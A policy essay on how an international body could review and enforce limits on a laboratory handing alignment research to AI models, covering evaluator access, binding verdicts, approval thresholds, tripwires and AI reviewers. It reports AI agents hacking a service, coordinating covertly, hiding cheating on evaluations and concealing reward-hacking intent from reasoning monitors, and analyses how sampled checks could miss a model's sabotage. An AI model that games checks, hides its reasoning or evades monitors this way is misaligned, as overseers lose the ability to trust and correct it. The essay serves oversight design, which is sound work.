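A laboratory that can't hide its secrets from reviewers may still try to control what they examine and what they say afterwards. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter on both points, with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They also want evaluators to be able to talk to staff one-to-one and go directly to the board, and they want companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

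The signatories don't specify who sets the scope. They want to protect evaluators from retaliation for choosing reasonable methods, but a company could grant that protection and still restrict the work to a harmless topic. OpenAI's pilots show how the company and evaluators can divide this power. According to OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

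Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

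For a handoff, Larkfield should define what it is claiming, and the panel should decide what to examine. Charnock and colleagues sensibly suggest that evaluators should get whatever they request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. The panel could then count an unconvincing reason against the application.

The signatories of the letter want evaluators to keep full editorial control over what they publish. A company could ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's terms for Transluce are looser, covering intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include almost anything. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. A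 similar rule would keep most handoff reviews secret, because the model under review may never be released.

Apollo's terms deal quite well with the smaller problem of when to publish what employees say. Apollo can't publish an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. A review body could apply the same rule to all redactions. Its board would read the full report, and the public version would state whether the redactions had affected the verdict.

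Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security hole, as long as the body does not approve the handoff in the meantime.

None of these terms guarantees that the evaluators are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, the standard that the letter gives as an example of good terms. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard can't stop evaluators from softening their findings in the hope of being invited back. Ties between evaluators and companies can be close. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A permanent body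 with a legal right of entry would at least have no need to soften its findings to be invited back.

### Publishing the methods instead

Plan A, the proposed US–China slowdown, would remove much of the need for managed access. Under its policy of "total research transparency", companies would publish their training code, model designs and experimental results. Outsiders could run nearly any experiment that a company's own researchers can, including further training. Customers' data would stay private, and so would the weights, which not even the researchers could view directly.

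The METR employee who writes at Planned Obsolescence thinks open research would greatly speed up safety work. During METR's study of several companies, a small group spent months as the only people at METR who could see and discuss all the evidence. Once the redactions were complete and the group could consult other experts, those experts raised many considerations it had missed. With open research, scientists could have these conversations from the start. Competitors' researchers could also report bad practice, and would have the expertise and a strong motive to do so.

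The obvious objection is that open research would help rivals at least as much. Planned Obsolescence accepts that the policy would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead over China. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, however, told 80,000 Hours that he wants other companies and countries to catch up to the frontier, so that no company or government has a monopoly on the most capable AI.

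Who is right depends mostly on whether the rest of Plan A is in place. If governments have capped AI capabilities and know where the chips are, a rival that reads about a better training method can't use it to race ahead. Without those limits, publication would help every competitor, including the careless ones. A secret project could also use the published research. Plan A's defenders reply that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That is probably true, but such a project might be dangerous even if it lagged behind.

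Publication would also weaken some safety tests. If Larkfield published the details of its honeypots, those details would end up in the training data of later models, which might learn to recognise the tests. Reviewers would therefore have to keep some tests private. Letting anyone experiment on an unreleased model would also let anyone look for the cryptographic weaknesses. Plan A allows a small amount of other sensitive information to be kept secret, but that exception would have to be applied broadly.

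A review body that starts without a US–China deal can't ask for total transparency. It could require laboratories to publish their alignment methods and failures, but to show the methods that make models more capable only to reviewers. This division would cause arguments, because some techniques improve both alignment and capabilities. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and then helped make chatbots a commercial success. When a technique is in dispute, the review body could publish how often it failed and keep the instructions for using it confidential.

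## Deciding whether the body's verdict binds

Suppose the reviewers get the access they need and the board refuses Larkfield's application. Whether Larkfield has to stop depends on how much force governments have given the verdict. The table shows four possibilities, from an opinion that anyone may ignore to an order under a treaty.

| Force of the verdict | Who enforces it | What a laboratory loses by ignoring it | What a host state loses by ignoring it |
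|---|---|---|---|
| Published opinion | Nobody, though customers, staff and insurers may react | Some of its reputation, and perhaps its insurance | Very little |
| Duty to answer the opinion in public | The host state's regulator or courts | A fine if it says nothing; a bad answer could also count against it in later lawsuits | Some embarrassment |
| Verdict that national regulators have agreed to apply | The host state's regulator | Permission to use the model this way, plus any fines | The trust of other regulators, who may stop accepting its findings |
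| Treaty power to forbid | The host state, with other members checking that it does | The same, and possibly access to chips and foreign markets | Its standing under the treaty, and trade if the members have agreed on penalties |

### Opinions and the duty to answer them

The UN's scientific panel on AI can only publish opinions. Its first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, examined how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face during a test. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), agents in separate runs coordinated through an internal software tool not designed for that purpose. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also hid attempts to cheat their evaluations. The panel concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that current training methods can lead agents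 to adopt their own goals.

The findings are serious, but the panel can't require OpenAI to change anything. Its work will inform a UN dialogue on AI governance in May 2027, more than seven months after the brief. If Larkfield received a similar opinion on its application, it could complete the handoff long before governments met to discuss it.

A non-binding opinion has more force if someone bases financial decisions on it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay from early 2026, proposes private organisations that would check laboratories' safety claims and report publicly, but have no veto. An insurer could make passing this check a condition of covering some of a laboratory's legal liability. Larkfield would then lose its cover if it ignored a bad review, although a rich enough company could do without the insurance.

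The essay also gives an example of what happens when no trusted body exists to give an opinion. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own safety policies. The policies were ambiguous, so people argued about them online.

A duty to answer would make an opinion harder to ignore. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot order anyone to act. But the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt them. More than 80% of the board's recommendations to all recipients have led to the changes it wanted. A review body would probably do worse, because the board usually makes recommendations after a publicly known crash, whereas Larkfield would be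 responding to a prediction. Governments would also have to pass a law to fine a laboratory that did not reply.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other groups argued that transparency will "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). They were writing about American law, but their reasoning applies at least as well to handoffs. Outsiders might never notice a bad handoff, so a laboratory that ignored the body's opinion might face no consequences.

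### Who would enforce a treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and then sets out the best-developed proposal for a binding verdict, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under the treaty, national AI institutes would set a computing-power threshold. They or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the company's security and management.

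The developer would have to convince the institutes that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk, including the risk of people losing control of it. The institutes could ask for a safety case showing that the risk was below a stated number. This has a precedent in nuclear regulation, where the US regulator's goal for new reactors is a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure development paused.

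The proposal's summary gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but its detailed provisions leave enforcement to states. Larkfield would therefore stop because the American government told it to, as it would if regulators had agreed informally to apply the verdict. The treaty would add a legal promise to other countries. A state that ignored it would be breaking international law, whereas a regulator can drop an informal agreement when a new government takes office.

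A binding verdict would matter only as far as other countries enforced it. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. Members could threaten to withhold chips or close their markets, but the treaty would need both the United States and China, and few countries could bear the consequences of punishing either.

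The treaty would also need changes to cover handoffs. Like Belfield's scheme, it regulates a model's development, but a handoff may come months later. The institutes may add other measures to the threshold, so they could include the share of alignment results that nobody checks. MIRI's draft agreement is stricter about training but has much the same gap.

A treaty would be slow, since the US Senate must approve one by a two-thirds majority. Governments could start sooner with a framework convention, in which they make general promises first and negotiate detailed protocols later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained few firm duties, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol's limits two years later. After the 1992 climate convention, they took five years to agree on the Kyoto Protocol. Scholefield and colleagues report that two legal scholars, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime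 Villalobos, advise listing the intended protocols at the outset, with a timetable. For a review body, the convention could begin with a duty to answer, and a protocol could later oblige regulators to apply the body's refusals.

### American laws that could carry a verdict

The verdict would need support in American law even if the United States joined a treaty. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. The courts probably couldn't enforce a refusal from the review body either, unless Congress told a regulator to act on it.

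Congress has several bills it could adapt. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It might not apply to Larkfield's handoff, because Larkfield could use the model only inside the company. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers risks from a model's development and use as well as its deployment, which helps with handoffs. But it defines a catastrophic risk partly as one arising from a single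 incident, and a bad handoff might cause harm gradually, over several generations of models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the closest fit. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require it to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could also enforce a verdict on Larkfield by requiring people to keep checking every alignment result until the review body approved a change.

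The Act's timing is a problem because most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. To have them in force by March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, Congress would have had to pass the Act in September 2026. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Another bill would similarly let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). If the review body refused Larkfield because of weak evidence, it would not have shown that the danger was immediate, so neither emergency power would be much use.

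Anthropic's draft bill would be a poor way to give the body's verdict legal force, for the same reason. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026), but they could not block the model themselves. A judge could halt it, but only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. To stop a handoff under the bill, the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was near, whereas the review body would expect Larkfield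 to prove that its plan was safe.

OpenAI wants outside evaluators to advise and governments to decide. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules and independent assessments in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, but gives assessors no veto. The company's proposal for international standards rules out approval requirements. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

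Separating advice from enforcement is reasonable, because researchers are better at judging evidence than at imposing penalties, but somebody must have a duty to act on the advice. The blueprint relies partly on a gate for government procurement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says this gate will bind only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The critique also says that legal liability for severe harms would create consequences for breaching the other obligations, but that the blueprint includes liability only as a general principle.

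A useful compromise would require the host state's regulator to enforce the body's refusal of a handoff unless, within say 14 days, the regulator published detailed reasons for overruling it. Congress would be more likely to accept this than a foreign veto. The requirement should apply only to refusals, so that a national regulator could still stop a handoff the body had approved.

The penalties would have to be large. A Senate bill from September 2025, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would fine companies at least $1 million a day for avoiding federal evaluation. At that minimum, ignoring a refusal for 90 days would cost Larkfield $90 million, less than one large training run, which might cost roughly $140 million. A company hoping to get three months ahead of its rivals might well pay the fine.

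### How sure the board should be before it approves

The more force a verdict has, the more important it is to know how much doubt the board should accept. Let *p* be the probability that Larkfield's case is sound, *B* the benefit of approving a sound case, and *H* the harm from approving an unsound one. If the board refuses, it gets neither. Approval has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*, so the board should approve only if

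*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

In the earlier example of a fairly careful panel, 72 of the 78 approved cases were sound, or about 92%. The sound approvals would gain 72*B* and the six unsound ones would lose 6*H*, so approving cases like these is worthwhile only if *H* is less than about 12 times *B*.

| Harm from a wrong approval, compared with the benefit of a right one | Probability needed to approve |
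|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 12 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

Larkfield can reapply, so *B*, the benefit of approval, is only what the world gains by having the handoff now instead of later. *H* is an average over wrong approvals, because some unsound cases describe models that happen to be safe. Suppose one wrong approval in ten leads to a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as *B* is good. Then *H* is 100 times *B*, and the board needs to be 99% sure that the case is sound.

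The panel in the example could not reach that level. If 80% of the submitted cases were sound and it passed 90% of those, it would have to pass less than about 3.7% of unsound cases, compared with 30% now. To demonstrate this, reviewers would have to catch about 80 cases with planted flaws in a row. The formula therefore can't settle a real application to the nearest percentage point, but using it requires members to state how bad they think a mistake would be. Anyone who would approve a case with a 92% chance of being sound is accepting that a wrong approval does at most 12 times as much harm as a right one does good.

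Competition raises *B*, since a refusal may let a more careless rival get ahead. If *B* were ten times as large, the 99% requirement would fall to about 91%. The standard therefore depends on whether the body can make rivals wait too.

A host state deciding alone would also tend to set the bar too low. If it received half the benefit of a handoff but suffered only 5% of the harm, it would approve at 91% confidence that the handoff was safe, when the world as a whole should insist on 99%. This is probably the simplest argument for giving other countries a binding say.

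The technical panel should estimate *p*, and the board should set the ratio of *H* to *B*, which is mostly a political judgement. The board should publish it before the first application arrives. Otherwise members could adjust it to get the result they wanted.

### What happens if the body misses its deadline

The rules also have to say whether silence counts as approval or refusal. The US Food and Drug Administration uses both rules. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. An unreviewed model would stay unreleased under the MONITOR Act, a US bill that would require approval, but could be released under a law that only lets officials block models.

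A missed deadline provides no evidence about the case. If 80% of the cases laboratories submit are sound, an unreviewed case has an 80% chance of being sound, and letting it through makes sense only if *H* is less than four times *B*. For a full handoff, the body's silence should clearly count as refusal. Treating it as approval would also reward Larkfield for sending 50,000 pages in the last week.

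But members could then block an application by stalling. A rival government could tell its reviewer to keep asking questions, and nobody would have to vote against Larkfield or give a reason. To prevent this, the clock should stop only while Larkfield owes the reviewers an answer. If the panel misses its deadline, the case should go to the board automatically, with a list of who was late. The board would have 14 days to refuse with reasons or grant one published extension. Meanwhile, Larkfield could continue any work the body had already approved. The right length for the main deadline depends on how fast AI research is moving, as it does for the waiting period Dario Amodei has proposed between models.

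If the body does not respond to a small request within 30 days, the request could count as approved. An example is a request to let a model fix known failures that have agreed benchmarks, where a mistake would probably do limited harm. This rule would let the reviewers concentrate on the applications that could do the most damage.

### Lending false legitimacy to a handoff

Critics could say that a review body would make premature handoffs more likely by making them look respectable. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has said tests cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". A June opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, likewise argued that nobody can yet say when a system has had enough testing to count as safe. An approval would imply confidence that the reviewers might not have. It might also lead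 Larkfield's worried employees to stop objecting and the national regulator to stop looking into the handoff.

Deferring to the body could make the world less safe even if the body caught most unsound handoffs. Suppose laboratories propose 20 unsound handoffs. Without the body, doubts among staff and officials would stop 16 of them, and four would go ahead. If everyone instead deferred to a body that passed 30% of unsound cases, six would go ahead. The essay in Hyperdimensional, which favours outside verification, warns that industry could capture the verifiers or that their work could become box-ticking. Either could make the problem worse.

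Laboratories already approve their own plans, and their assurances can mislead people just as the body's approval could. The body would improve on this only if its judgement were better than the checks it displaced, so it should be designed to leave those checks in place. National regulators would keep the power to refuse, and an approval would not protect Larkfield from lawsuits. The published verdict would name the model, tasks and period it covered, and include any dissent and the reviewers' record of finding deliberately planted flaws.

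The objection is strongest against a body that can only advise. Larkfield would advertise a favourable opinion and ignore an unfavourable one, so the body could lend legitimacy to handoffs without being able to stop any. Making refusals binding would remove that imbalance. Until they are, the body should probably publish its criticisms of a case and withhold overall approval.

### Driving the work into secrecy

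If refusals are binding, however, a laboratory that expects to be refused might never apply. Alignment experiments need little computing power, so Larkfield could let its model judge the results while a nominal supervisor signed them off. The handoff would then be riskier, and the public would not know about it.

How much harm refusal prevents depends on how many refused laboratories would go ahead secretly and how much more harmful secrecy would make a failure. If one in four went ahead secretly, and secrecy made a failure four times as harmful, refusing unsound cases would prevent no harm on average. If only one in 20 did, refusal would prevent about 80% of the harm.

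Several things would help keep that number low. Many people at Larkfield would know who was really checking the results, and the body could protect and reward those who reported a hidden handoff. Larkfield would also struggle to use the research later, because reviewers of its next safety case would ask where the results came from. The penalty for hiding a handoff should harm a laboratory much more than a refusal would, but it should be smaller if the laboratory confesses early. When the body refuses a handoff, it should also offer to consider a smaller one.

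These measures would work less well if the host state helped hide the handoff. It could move Larkfield's project into a classified military programme, where whistleblowers would risk prison and foreign reviewers would have no access. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would ideally cover government and military models too. But governments that accept binding refusals for companies may well insist on exempting themselves. If they do, the body should at least require them to declare when a laboratory's alignment work moves into an exempt programme, so that other members know the review has ended without a verdict.

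## Keeping review in step with research done at machine speed

While reviewers study one of Larkfield's models, the company's other models keep doing research. By the time the board votes, Larkfield may have built a better model and lost interest in the one it submitted.

### How much research fits into one review

Suppose a review takes 75 days, the midpoint of the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed as a compulsory wait between models. One real assessment took about as long. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.

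If research runs at *s* times human pace, a 75-day review spans 75 × *s* days of human-pace work. The last column shows how short a review would have to be to span only 75 days of such work.

| Pace of research (*s*) | Human-pace work done during a 75-day review | Review length that spans 75 days of human-pace work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 days | 75 days |
| 2 | 150 days | 37.5 days |
| 3 | 225 days | 25 days |
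| 10 | 750 days, about two years | 7.5 days |
| 100 | 7,500 days, about 20 years | 18 hours |

METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a pace of about 2, though alignment research may be moving more slowly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A pace of 10 is a guess about the future, and 100 is the speed Kokotajlo imagines in Plan A.

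Some research steps will not speed up much. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) points out that a laboratory with a million plausible ideas might still wait six months for one decisive measurement.

A slow review also does less damage if Larkfield is willing to keep using the model it submitted. The verdict loses most of its value if Larkfield wants to switch to a newer model, or if someone discovers during the review that one of the tests doesn't work.

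### How many reviews would be open at once

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If Larkfield worked at the same rate and had to submit every model, the review body would receive one about every 12 days.

Under Little's law, from queueing theory, the average number of cases open at once equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one takes. Here that is 1/12 × 75, or 6.25. With seven reviewers on each case, Larkfield alone would need about 44 reviewers, more than the 40 in the earlier estimate of the body's payroll.

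The law applies only if the body closes cases as fast as they arrive. If it had enough staff for only three reviews at a time, it would close a case every 25 days while a new one arrived every 12, and so fall behind by about 16 cases a year.

Model releases are an imperfect proxy for handoff decisions. Most releases involve no handoff of alignment work, and the last of Google's four models scored only one point above its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index. A laboratory can also hand work to a model it never releases. Nobody has published a count of handoff decisions, so the body would have to base its staffing on a guess and correct it quickly.

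### Making each new model wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among five principles for American legislation. A laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The wait would give reviewers time, and it would slow progress because older, weaker models would have to do the work in the meantime.

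The wait might not slow progress very much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and he stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

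Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between this and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. Lifland expects 14-day waits to delay full automation by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps them up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He optimistically supposes that a runaway would take six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

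Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lifland thinks the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. For a review body, what a laboratory may do during a wait therefore matters more than how long the wait lasts.

Neither version of the wait would delay a handoff like Larkfield's. Anthropic's promise covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so a new model could start judging alignment results on its first day. This exemption makes sense because it lets safety researchers use the best model before anyone else does. A review body could keep most of that benefit by letting the new model do alignment research during the wait, as long as people check all of its work.

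A laboratory could also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. The body should therefore compare each model with the last one it approved, however many versions have come in between.

### Approving a handoff in stages

With staged approval, Larkfield could start on the safer work while reviewers study the rest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already sets different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that every developer show adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds before continuing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they want the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but they don't specify where the threshold is or how a laboratory would pass.

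Stages for a handoff could look like this:

| Stage | What the model may do | What people check | Evidence for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix known failures that have agreed benchmarks | A random sample of fixes | Whether the fixes hold up in new tests |
| 2 | Choose experiments | Every result | How often people reject its choices or find errors |
| 3 | Judge results as well | A random half | How often people disagree with its judgements |
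| 4 | The same | A random 5% | Whether errors become more common as people check less |

The last step, from stage 3 to stage 4, is larger than it looks. Suppose the model sabotages ten results and can't predict which results people will check, and people would recognise any sabotaged result they checked. The probability that all ten escape detection would be about 0.1% at stage 3 and 60% at stage 4. So reviewers should not treat a good record at stage 3 as nearly enough to justify moving to stage 4.

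Staging is slow. Four reviews of 75 days take 300 days, during which a laboratory with a new model every 12 days would have built 25. Evidence from one model also may not apply to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a laboratory continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. But OpenAI admits that it is hard to make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

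Each approval may also make the next refusal harder. By stage 3, Larkfield may have moved half its checkers to other jobs, so sending the work back to people would mean stopping most of it. The body should require Larkfield, as a condition of every approval, to keep enough trained staff to go back one stage.

### Letting approvals expire

An approval without an end date would soon cover work that no reviewer had considered. The body could instead end each approval after 90 days or 3,000 results, whichever came first. With only the time limit, Larkfield could do much more research under the same approval if its pace increased. At 1,000 results a month, it would reach both limits at about the same time. If output rose tenfold, it would reach 3,000 results in nine days and would have to return for another review.

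The approval should also lapse when the model changes. Inspectors could enforce this by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, but the rule is far too strict by itself because laboratories adjust their models constantly. If every adjustment needed a 75-day review, Larkfield would be about six models ahead by the time it received each approval.

A better rule would have two tracks. Models that differ little from the last fully reviewed one would get a 14-day comparison, and all others would get the full review. If one model in six needed the full review, Larkfield would have about two cases open at once instead of six.

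The weakness is in deciding which changes are small. Researchers have undone a model's safety training by training it on ten examples, so a slight change to the weights can change behaviour a lot. The short review should therefore repeat all the tests of trustworthiness and save time elsewhere, for instance by not re-examining how Larkfield's staff check results. It should also count changes cumulatively, so that five small ones in a row can trigger a full review.

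### Tripwires that suspend an approval

A tripwire is an event, agreed in advance, that suspends an approval as soon as anyone observes it. For Larkfield, tripwires might include the model altering a record of its own work, or an unchecked result appearing in a safety case. After a suspension, Larkfield could not resume the work until the body agreed.

OpenAI has shown that a laboratory can stop its models quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which models produce output for research, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and that training stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet. According to CPO Magazine, for some alerts a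 human investigator must shut the process down unless they establish within a limited time that the alarm is false. A review body should also make shutdown the default, so that a suspect job does not continue because an investigator is busy.

The 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to stop the job, and noticing the problem can take much longer. Frontier describes how Google DeepMind put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents correctly reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix, but the contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, before any person had read the complaints. Some tripwires would therefore have to work without waiting for a person.

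Automatic tripwires cause false alarms. If a test that runs once a day gives a false alarm 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days is about 60%. To bring that below 10%, the daily rate would have to be under about one in 850. Too many false alarms would tempt Larkfield's staff to weaken the test, and perhaps tempt the inspectors to let them. One remedy is to pause the work for a few hours after a first alarm, run a different test, and suspend the approval only if that test also raises an alarm.

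Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already done. If a weekly test fails, a model producing 1,000 results a month will have produced about 230 since the last successful test, and other researchers may have relied on them. Larkfield should set all those results aside until people have checked them.

Some of the most worrying failures, such as quietly neglecting a promising line of research, might not set off any tripwire. Training can also make failures harder to detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Baker and colleagues rewarded coding agents for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention. The body should therefore keep its tripwires, like other detection tools, out of training, and should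 withhold from the laboratory exactly how at least some of them work.

### Inspectors who stay on site

Inspectors who work permanently at a laboratory could begin each review knowing the staff, the logs and the previous model. They could also notice within a day that Larkfield had stopped checking results. Amodei wants American law to require embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some, and he says a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

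A few resident inspectors can't watch everything. According to Frontier, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time in August on its most-used internal platform. Four inspectors would each have 7,500 agents to watch. They would have to rely on automated monitors and spend their own time finding out whether the monitors work and whether the counts of checked results are honest, and following up on what worried employees tell them.

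Resident inspectors may also come to like the people they inspect, or to share their assumptions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one nuclear plant. Seven years would be far too long in AI. Moving inspectors every 12 months would be more sensible, with the moves staggered so that someone always remembers the previous review. Residents should report facts to the panel and leave the verdict to people who aren't based at Larkfield.

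### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers are the only remedy that could speed up along with the research. They could read every log, rerun experiments, and search a safety case for contradictions at any hour. The time saved depends on how much work is left for people. If AI could do 60% of a 75-day review ten times as fast, the review would still take about 35 days. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, people would need 30 days for theirs.

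Monitoring would also take a lot of computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the company needs during development. A body that monitored laboratories on a similar scale could not pay for that from a budget for 40 reviewers, so laboratories would probably have to provide the computing and let the inspectors control it.

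The more serious problem is that AI reviewers may share the faults of the models they review. Developers train their models on much of the same text, often with similar methods, and sometimes on the output of other models. As a result, two models can accept the same bad argument. They may also share errors that training on human approval does not remove.

Adding more copies of an AI reviewer would help surprisingly little. Suppose one copy misses 10% of the flaws in safety cases, and 8% of all flaws fall in a blind spot that every copy shares. A thousand copies together would catch nearly all the other flaws but still miss that 8%.

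AI reviewers might also pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* finds that cheating to pass an automated check arises spontaneously in teams of AI agents and spreads very easily between them. If reviewers earned a good score for finishing cases, one of them might discover how to produce convincing reports without doing the work, and the rest might copy it. The DeepMind conference gives some reason for hope, because several agents from the same experiment as the cheats recognised the cheating and said so. Agents that work together therefore do not necessarily share every fault.

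To reduce the risk, the body could use models from several developers, including at least one from a different country, and run them inside Larkfield's secure room so that the evidence stays there. It could keep the models from communicating until each has written a report, a rule that should also apply to human reviewers. It could also plant flaws in cases and measure which kinds every model misses. People should then examine the parts of every application where those kinds of flaws could occur.

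A body that accepted AI verdicts without checking them would itself be making the kind of handoff it was set up to review. AI reviewers should therefore look for flaws, which people can confirm one at a time. If an AI reviewer reports that Larkfield counted the same result twice, someone can look at the two entries. A report that the case contains no flaws gives people nothing specific to confirm, so it should carry very little weight.

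### Why computers could check the Riemann hypothesis in a day

In November 2026, people verified a machine's work almost immediately without reading it. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

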